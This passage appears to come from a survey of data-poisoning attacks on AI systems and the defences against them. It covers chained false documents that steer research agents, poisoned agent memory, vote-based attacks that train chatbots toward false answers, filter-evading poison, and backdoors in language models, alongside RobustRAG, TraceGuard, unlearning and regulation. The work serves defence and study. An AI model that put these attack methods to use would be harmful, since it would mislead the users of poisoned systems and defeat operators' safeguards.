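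The researchers put the texts into the collections themselves, whereas a real attacker has to get a page into the search results. Getting a page in is easiest for questions that few honest pages answer. Chatbots repeated the claims on the reporter's page about hot-dog-eating journalists within a day, and hardly any other pages covered that topic.

### Linked documents in research agents

Research agents run a first search, draw up a list of smaller questions, search for each one and combine the findings into a long report. A false document found early can therefore also influence what the agent searches for next.

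In *FORGE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this with an open-source agent called gpt-researcher and 25 research questions. For each question, they wrote a chain of five false documents. Each document argued for its own claim and cited the earlier documents' conclusions as established findings, so five pages by one author looked like several sources reaching the same conclusion. Working offline, the researchers mixed the false documents with real search results, ranked them together and passed on only as many as the search had originally returned, so each false document that got through displaced a real one.

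They measured the damage by extracting 30 claims from each report and checking which ones matched the false documents:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_{c}\text{infected}(c)\,w(c)}{\sum_{c}w(c)}$$

Here infected(*c*) is 1 if claim *c* matches and 0 if it doesn't. The weight *w*(*c*) is 4 for a simple factual claim, 7 for a claim about causes and 8 for one that frames the whole topic. The researchers chose these weights themselves, but other weightings gave the same overall pattern. A language model did the matching, and human reviewers agreed with it on about 95 percent of a sample of 300 claims.

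With all five documents, the average score was 26.4 percent. It was highest for questions about future trends, at 35.1 percent, and lowest for comparisons of methods, at 14.2 percent. With a single document, the score still averaged about 12.6 percent across the categories, although Pan and colleagues describe isolated false documents as weak.

The clearest evidence that links matter comes from a comparison on ten of the questions, with five false documents each time:

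| False documents | Score |
|---|---|
| Made as in PoisonedRAG | 23.0% |
| Different documents that state their claims without arguing for them | 20.6% |
| Documents that each argue for their claim | 27.9% |
| Documents that argue for their claims and build on each other | 38.5% |

The last two kinds infected almost the same share of simple factual claims, about 38 percent. Linking the documents mainly affected the report's explanations and overall framing, raising the share of infected claims about causes from 30 to 45 percent and the share of infected framing claims from 28 to 50 percent.

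In one run, a user asked about the state of commercial nuclear fusion, and the false documents promoted a method called sonofusion. The agent added questions about sonofusion to its plan, and the best matches for those questions were more of the false documents. False documents made up 86 percent of what the agent retrieved.

To separate the effect of the plan from that of the evidence, Pan and colleagues saved the agent's lists of questions from runs with one and with five false documents. They then reused each list with either number of false documents in the search results:

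| List of questions taken from | One false document in the results | Five false documents in the results |
|---|---|---|
| A run with one false document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| A run with five false documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

Four extra false documents made no difference if the agent never asked the questions they answered. The results are somewhat noisy, since a nearly identical set-up scored 26.4 percent in the main experiment and 29.5 percent here, but the plan had a larger effect than that 3.1-point difference.

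Pan and colleagues conclude that the false documents' share of the retrieved pool matters more than their number. They base this on a comparison with two other agents, where five linked documents scored only 7.5 and 15.9 percent on the ten questions. But those agents also plan and filter differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the share. Changing how many documents one system retrieves is a better test. When gpt-researcher retrieved 20 documents, the score fell from 38.5 to 23.9 percent, which agrees with the PoisonedRAG result for larger *k*.

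The best defence in the experiment reminded the agent of the user's original question whenever it proposed new ones. With this defence, the score fell to 18.3 percent and the reports' quality ratings rose. The false documents remain in the search results, so an attacker could adapt by writing documents closer to the original question. Live search engines consider a site's reputation and filter spam, which the simulation left out. Pan and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper bound.

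### False notes in an agent's memory

An agent with a memory can turn one bad search into a lasting error. Suppose the travel assistant finds a false page about the mountain road and saves the note "road closed until April". The next day it plans a trip from its notes without searching again. The page may have disappeared by then, but the note remains. If several users share the memory, the error affects them too.

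Notes also tend to omit their source. The original page had an address, a publisher and a date that the assistant could check. The note may contain only the conclusion, in the assistant's own words, and the assistant has no obvious reason to distrust it. If the assistant later summarises the note in a trip plan and saves the plan, its memory will contain two entries that agree but come from the same false page.

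*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) measured what happens when a system counts such copies as separate evidence. A language model wrote up to 32 reports on the same artificial document, and a simple method combined them as if they were independent. The method's ranges should have contained the true value 95 percent of the time, but they did so 94 percent of the time with one report and only 26 percent with 32. The extra reports narrowed the ranges while adding little new information.

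If the errors of *m* reports all have the same correlation *ρ* with each other, the reports are worth only

$$m_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1+\rho(m-1)}$$

independent ones. With *ρ* = 0.5, 32 reports are worth 1.94, and no number of reports could be worth more than two. An assistant can create this problem without an attacker, for example by giving one page to several agents and treating their agreement as confirmation.

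To correct its memory, the assistant has to know which notes depend on which page, so that it can delete or recheck them all if the page turns out to be false. Bara describes a proposal by Louck (2026) that ties the authority of information to its origin, even after an agent transforms the information. A rewritten note would then have no more authority than the page it came from.

### Votes that reach every user

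Some chatbot providers collect users' votes on answers and later train their models on those votes. A false note in an agent's memory affects only the people who share that memory, but training on votes changes the model for everyone.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker with an ordinary account can train a model towards a false answer by choosing only the questions and the votes, even though the model writes the answers. The attacker words questions so that the model gives the false answer some of the time, and votes for that answer when it appears. The attacker would have nothing to vote for if the model never gave the false answer, and the vote would teach the model very little if it always did.

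Hillel and colleagues first measured how much this kind of training could change a model if an attacker could put examples directly into the data. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 examples, 200 of them false. Afterwards it chose the false claim in 97 percent of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 93 percent of open questions. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2 to 62.9 percent, so the test would not have revealed the attack.

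These figures are an upper limit for an ordinary user, because the false examples made up 10 percent of the data in the 2,000-example test, a far larger share than one user would have on a popular service. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that the number of false examples may matter more than their share, but they studied other kinds of training and did not test votes. Hillel and colleagues also report that prompts and votes alone could plant invented facts and false financial news, and make the model write less secure code.

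A limit on votes per account would add little to the attacker's effort, since accounts are easy to get. Requiring agreement between different users would be harder to get around, but honest users rarely ask exactly the same question, so the provider would first have to group similar questions and answers.

### Answering from each document separately

An ordinary RAG system gives the model all the retrieved passages together, so a single false one can affect how the model interprets the rest. *RobustRAG*, a defence by Xiang and colleagues, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. This resembles voting among separately trained models, but it divides the retrieved passages instead of the training data.

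For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a simple vote. Suppose it retrieves ten pages about the mountain road, one of them false. Of the nine honest pages, six lead to the answer "open", two to "closed" and one to no answer. The false page can add only one vote to "closed", so "open" wins whatever that page contains. As with voting models, the certificate depends on the gap between the top two answers, but here each false page can narrow that gap by only one vote instead of two.

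Free-form answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" mean the same thing. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword and discards the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords, without access to the passages. Another version runs the model on each passage separately and adds up the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token, so one passage can contribute at most 1 to any token's total.

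The table shows the keyword version's results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, except that the multiple-choice row uses a simple vote. The last column is a guarantee that holds when an attacker controls one of the ten passages and knows exactly how the defence works.

| Task | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current events, multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
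| Current events, short answers | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| General questions, short answers | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Short biographies (score out of 100) | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

The defence barely reduces accuracy on short answers, but biographies score nearly ten points lower because the keywords leave out detail. The guarantee covers only about half of the short answers that the system would normally get right. In an actual PoisonedRAG attack, accuracy on the two short-answer tasks stayed at 64 and 55 percent, and the attacker's answer appeared 11 and 9 percent of the time. *RAGSentinel* (2026) reports a similar effect on a newer model, with RobustRAG cutting PoisonedRAG's success rate from 38 to 6 percent and the paper's own method cutting it to 3 percent.

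RobustRAG took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) points out that the number of model calls grows with the number of documents, which makes the method expensive for live services. Answering from each document separately also works badly when a question requires facts from two documents, and Xiang and colleagues did not test such questions. The method also cannot help if the planted documents are true but all favour one side, because each separate answer would be accurate.

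### When one publisher supplies several documents

The guarantee depends on the number of false passages, so it weakens as the attacker gets more of them into the results, and reaches zero when five of the ten are false. Xiang and colleagues consider only a few false passages realistic for web search, since an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top-ranked sites. But a publisher with dozens of sites, such as the Pravda network, could supply several of the top results for an obscure question.

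The keyword version's standard settings for short answers keep any keyword that appears in at least two of the ten passages, if all ten produce an answer. To add a new keyword, an attacker therefore needs only two false passages that use the same word. The attacker's answer would then be one of the model's options, though the model might still prefer the correct answer, which would also be among the keywords.

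A system could instead give each owner one vote. Suppose five of the ten pages about the mountain road belong to the attacker and say "closed". The other five have different owners, and four of them say "open". "Closed" wins by five to four if the system counts pages, but "open" wins by four to one if it counts owners. To win, the attacker would then need pages that appeared to belong to at least five different owners. The certificate would apply to false owners instead of false pages.

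The system has to group pages by owner before it picks its ten. Otherwise the attacker's five pages still push out five honest ones, even if they later count as one vote. The retriever could allow each owner only one or two places in the results.

Grouping documents by owner does not show where the owners got their information. If four newspapers with different owners reprint a false agency report, the report gets four votes under grouping by owner but only one under grouping by origin. Dates are another clue. Ten sites that first mention a road closure within the same hour may be copying each other, while a page that was online before anyone had a reason to lie about the road is less likely to be part of the attack. But a real closure also produces a sudden burst of pages, so a system that distrusted such bursts would be slow to report it.

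Ownership and origin are often difficult to establish, so a designer may prefer to compare the documents' text. Bara shows why this can't work in general. Suppose a page says the road is closed, and pages of this kind are right with probability *p* = 0.8. A second page says the same in the same words. If it is a copy, the probability that the road is closed remains 80 percent. If its author checked independently, and the road was equally likely to be open or closed beforehand, the probability is

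$$\frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}=\frac{0.64}{0.68}\approx 94\%$$

The text is identical in both cases, so a system given only the text must give the same estimate for both, and that estimate will be wrong by at least 7 percentage points in one of them.

Bara also tested a program that grouped reports by similarity. When he changed only how the reports presented their material, the average number of groups changed by 1.4. When he changed the number of true origins by a factor of four, the average changed by only 0.04.

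Other published tests don't group documents by owner or date either. *GuardRAG* (2026) groups retrieved documents by content and removes suspicious groups. *GuardRAG* warns that this method becomes unreliable when the system retrieves only a few false documents, and that it may discard honest documents because they agree with each other. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) looks for contradictions between documents and accounts for each document's reliability.

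*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a method that ranks documents partly by source type. Over ten queries, the method reduced the average rate of false documents in the results only from 0.32 to 0.28. An attacker could also keep a false document from being ranked lower by giving it a more trustworthy source label.

Bara's main experiment is closer to a test of grouping by origin. With 16 reports from 16 different documents, a method that treated every report as independent was as well calibrated as methods that used the documents' origins. With fewer documents, using the origins helped, but some overconfidence remained because the model tended to repeat its mistakes. Allowing for this repetition corrected the overconfidence. However, the documents were artificial and their origins were known in advance. On the open web, an attacker can invent origins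 as well as accounts, so the system would still need evidence of origin that is hard to fake.

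## Screening, delaying and undoing updates

An operator who can't establish where an observation came from can still screen the observation itself, or wait before letting the system learn from it. If false data get through anyway, the operator can try to undo their effect on the system. Screening and delaying don't depend on who sent the data, but undoing an attack is much easier if the operator knows who did.

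### Filters that look for outliers

An outlier filter discards observations that differ too much from the rest. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presents attacks meant to defeat five common filters. One discards observations that are far from their nearest neighbours. Another trains a model on all the data and discards the observations that the model fits worst. A third uses singular-value decomposition to find the main directions in which the data vary, and discards observations that lie far outside them.

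These filters judge each observation against a dataset that already contains the attacker's other observations. The attacker therefore faces the same two-level problem as before, with one added condition:

$$\max_{P}\;A\big(\hat\theta(D\cup P)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P\subset F(D\cup P)$$

*F* is the region that the filter accepts. It depends on *P*, so the poisoned observations can help each other to pass.

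Koh, Steinhardt and Liang placed their poisoned points close together inside that region, so each point had very near neighbours. A tight group also pulls the model towards it, so the model fits those points well. The group can also create a direction of variation that the third filter treats as normal, much as junk traffic did with the PCA detector. Adding 3 percent poisoned data raised the error of a spam classifier from 3 to 24 percent and that of a film-review classifier from 12 to 29 percent. The filters stopped older attacks that were not designed to avoid them, so they still protect against careless attackers.

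Filters also miss many images that an attacker has altered only slightly. *Witches' Brew* (2020) describes an attack that poisoned 4 percent of the CIFAR-10 photographs, or about 2,000 images. An outlier filter that discarded 500 images caught 248 of the poisoned ones, while discarding 500 at random would have caught 200. Discarding 1,000 images still left more than three quarters of the poisoned ones in the training data.

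### Testing whether new data do harm

The SpamBayes researchers tested a defence called Reject on Negative Impact (RONI) against their own dictionary emails. RONI measures how training on an email changes the filter's accuracy, regardless of how the email looks. For each new email, they drew 20 training emails and 50 test emails from the existing mail five times, and averaged the new email's effect on the number of mistakes.

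Training on any kind of dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate emails the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between these figures separated dictionary emails from ordinary spam perfectly, although the researchers tested only 120 ordinary spam emails.

RONI can measure the effect of one email because the training sample is small. In a large dataset, each false observation may do too little harm to notice. Suppose the map service has a trustworthy sensor that shows 50 km/h, and rejects any report that would move the average more than 1 km/h from that speed. With 70 honest phones on the road, one report of zero moves the average by 0.7 km/h and passes. Thirty such reports together move it by 15 km/h.

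Testing the thirty reports as a batch would expose them, but rejecting a batch also discards the genuine reports in it. An attacker who adds false reports to every batch could stop the service from learning at all.

The test data also have to be trustworthy. In the SpamBayes experiment they came from the existing mail, which an earlier attack could have poisoned. The test data must also include the kind of input the attacker wants to affect, which is why RONI missed the emails aimed at one future message.

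### Poison that has to influence the model

An attacker can disguise a false observation, but the attack fails unless the observation changes what the model learns. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for collections of images paired with text, based on this argument. A few poisoned pairs can outweigh a large clean collection only if they repeat a pattern and all push the model in the same direction. The researchers expected this repetition to leave traces in the data that a defender could find before training.

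TraceGuard looks for such traces with six measurements. If an attacker attaches one phrase to pictures of many different things, for example, the texts resemble each other but the pictures don't. For one measurement, TraceGuard deletes a phrase from a text and checks whether the rest fits better with the texts of similar pictures. It uses the measurements to rank all the pairs in five ways, and looks for pairs near the top of several rankings. It calculates from the data how many pairs to remove, since the defender doesn't know how much is poisoned.

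Across 19 attacks, the filter removed an average of 98.4 percent of the poisoned pairs and 5.4 percent of the clean ones. After training on the filtered data, 13 of the 19 attacks succeeded at most 1 percent of the time, although one of those had hardly worked before filtering. The rival filter that caught the most poison removed 46.9 percent of it and 23.0 percent of the clean pairs.

Even at these rates, most of what the filter removes may be clean. In a collection of a million pairs with a thousand poisoned ones, it would remove about 984 poisoned pairs and 54,000 clean ones. When Li and colleagues ran TraceGuard on collections with no poison, it removed 5 to 10 percent of each single-source collection and 20 percent of one that mixed several sources. The filter may therefore discard more clean data for operators who deliberately collect from many kinds of source.

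The researchers then let attackers adapt to the filter. In one attack, changing both the images and the wording cut the share of poison removed to 1 percent, but it also cut the attack's success against an undefended model from 87 to 8 percent. This supports the argument that influence is hard to hide. In another attack, using two alternative phrasings hid 87 percent of the poison from the filter, and the attack then worked 16 percent of the time despite the filter, up from less than 2 percent. So these six measurements can miss effective poison, because they detect only some of the likely signs that it has changed what the model learns.

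Filters can also miss small amounts of poison. In a test that varied the amount of poison in one attack, TraceGuard missed it at all four levels below 5 percent. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor in language models made up at most 0.0035 percent of the training text, though the comparison is loose because those models learned from text alone. The few poisoned pairs that a filter misses can be enough for an attack to work. TraceGuard removed 91 percent of the poison in one attack, but the attack still worked about 94 percent of the time.

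### Waiting before learning

Delaying an update lets a filter use what the operator learns after a report arrives, such as complaints, sensor readings or evidence that accounts were false. Suppose the map service holds every report for a day and closes 90 percent of false accounts in that time. An attacker who needs 100 accounts to survive must open about 1,000, so the cost at US prices rises from $26 to $260.

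The service can't hold back its live speeds for a day, because drivers need to know about a jam within minutes. It can delay updates only to the long-term profile, which then also adapts more slowly to real changes.

An operator can also release a new model in stages, perhaps to 1 percent of users first, and withdraw it if complaints rise. This would catch a spam filter that hid a third of legitimate mail, but probably not the attack that hides a competitor's bid, which affects one email to one organisation. That organisation may not be in the first group, and may never learn that it missed an email.

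Before each release, the operator can run the old and new models on the same fixed inputs and compare the results. This catches a sudden loss of general accuracy, but it can miss a slow attack if each model is compared only with the one before it. If a traffic service lets its estimate of the usual speed on a road fall by 1 km/h per release, an attacker can lower it from 50 to 30 km/h over 20 releases without any release failing the test. Comparing each version with a much older one would reveal the change, but long-term roadworks would produce the same result, so someone would have to check the road to find the cause.

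Backdoors are the hardest attacks to catch with any of these methods. The model behaves normally until the attacker uses the trigger, so nobody complains during the delay or the staged release. The attacker can wait until every user has the new version. If the trigger occurs in one input in a million, a fixed test with 10,000 inputs has about a 1 percent chance of including it. An operator can add tests for particular harmful actions, but has to guess which inputs might trigger them.

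### Removing a false source

To undo an attack, an operator has to know which observations to remove. This requires a record of each observation's source and arrival time, and of the models or profiles that learned from it.

Removing data from an average is easy. Suppose a profile is the mean of 100 reports, of which 70 honest ones say 50 km/h and 30 from an attacker say 5 km/h. The mean is 36.5 km/h. If the service knows which 30 reports to remove, it can calculate

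$$\frac{100\times 36.5-30\times 5}{70}=50$$

and the profile is correct again. But subtraction doesn't restore honest reports that the service rejected because they were too far from the false average. To recover those, the service has to store rejected reports too, go back to a copy of the profile from before the attack, and process the honest reports again in order.

Some designs reduce the computation needed to undo the effects of false data. If an operator has divided the data by source among 50 voting models, removing one source means retraining only one of them. An operator with a single large model has to either retrain it from the beginning without the false data or restore an older version, which also loses everything the model has learned from honest data since then.

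### Can a model unlearn poison?

Machine unlearning adjusts a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, using less computation than retraining the model without that data. Researchers developed it mainly to handle people's requests that companies delete their personal data.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models (*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, 2024). They gave each method a complete list of the poisoned examples, which is more than most operators would have. None could undo every type of attack, and a method's success depended on the task. The researchers concluded that current methods offer limited benefit over retraining.

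They also devised a test for traces that are too faint to affect accuracy. They added random noise *ξ* to some training examples and kept a copy of it. After unlearning, they calculated for each example

$$I=\frac{g\cdot\xi}{\sigma\,\lVert g\rVert}$$

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise and *g* describes how the model's error changes when the original example changes slightly. If the model had never learned from the noise, *I* would average zero. A higher average shows that the model still carries some influence from data it was supposed to forget. An operator could pass an ordinary accuracy test and still fail this one.

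*MUBox* (2025), a framework for testing unlearning methods, also found that results vary a lot with the type of poisoning and its setting. One method handled 2,500 mislabelled images but failed to preserve the model's accuracy when removing 5,000.

Operators usually find only part of the poison. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, showed that even full retraining then fails, because the new model learns the backdoor from the poison that remains. They manipulated 1 percent of the training data, and finding 80 percent of the manipulated samples was not enough. In CIFAR-10, an operator who found 400 of the 500 poisoned images would leave 100, which could be enough to restore the backdoor.

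One unlearning method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, did better than retraining. It weakens the parameters that matter especially to the known poisoned examples. It removed a simple backdoor when Goel and colleagues identified only 10 percent of the poisoned images, presumably because the rest relied on the same parameters. However, it substantially reduced the model's general accuracy, and it failed completely when the manipulation swapped labels between two classes, such as cats and dogs. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) developed a version that reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68 to 1.41 percent.

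These results are a good reason to record where data came from. A filter that examines content may find 80 percent of the poison, but an operator who knows that it all came through one supplier can remove everything from that supplier. If the supplier provided 2 percent of the data and half of it was false, this removes all the poison and about 1 percent of the honest data. It doesn't work if the attacker used many suppliers, or if the records can't link them.

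Attackers can also make recovery more expensive. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes users who submit data chosen to slow down unlearning and later ask the operator to delete it. This is possible because some unlearning methods take longer for some data than for others. An operator who has promised to honour every deletion request would have to pay for the extra computing.

### What official texts ask for

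Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. It requires their security to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on training data, including data poisoning, but it doesn't specify which measures. Article 15(4) adds a duty for high-risk systems that keep learning after release, but that duty concerns biased outputs that feed back into later inputs. Ordinary spam filters and shopping recommenders generally fall outside both rules.

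These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has moved the date to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues describes the known defences and their weaknesses but imposes no duties. The defences include filtering training data, robust training methods and voting among models.

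The US agencies CISA, the NSA and the FBI published *AI Data Security* in May 2025 with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. Its advice is more practical, though it isn't binding either. It recommends using reliable sources, tracking where data come from, and using hashes and digital signatures to check that nobody has altered the data. For poisoning in particular, it suggests detecting anomalies, cleaning the data and combining the predictions of several different models.

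None of the three texts requires different kinds of source to agree before a system learns something. The agencies' advice to combine models comes closest, but models that train on the same data can all learn the same false claim. Signatures and records of origin aren't enough by themselves, since one person with a thousand accounts can send a thousand reports, each with a valid signature and a complete record.
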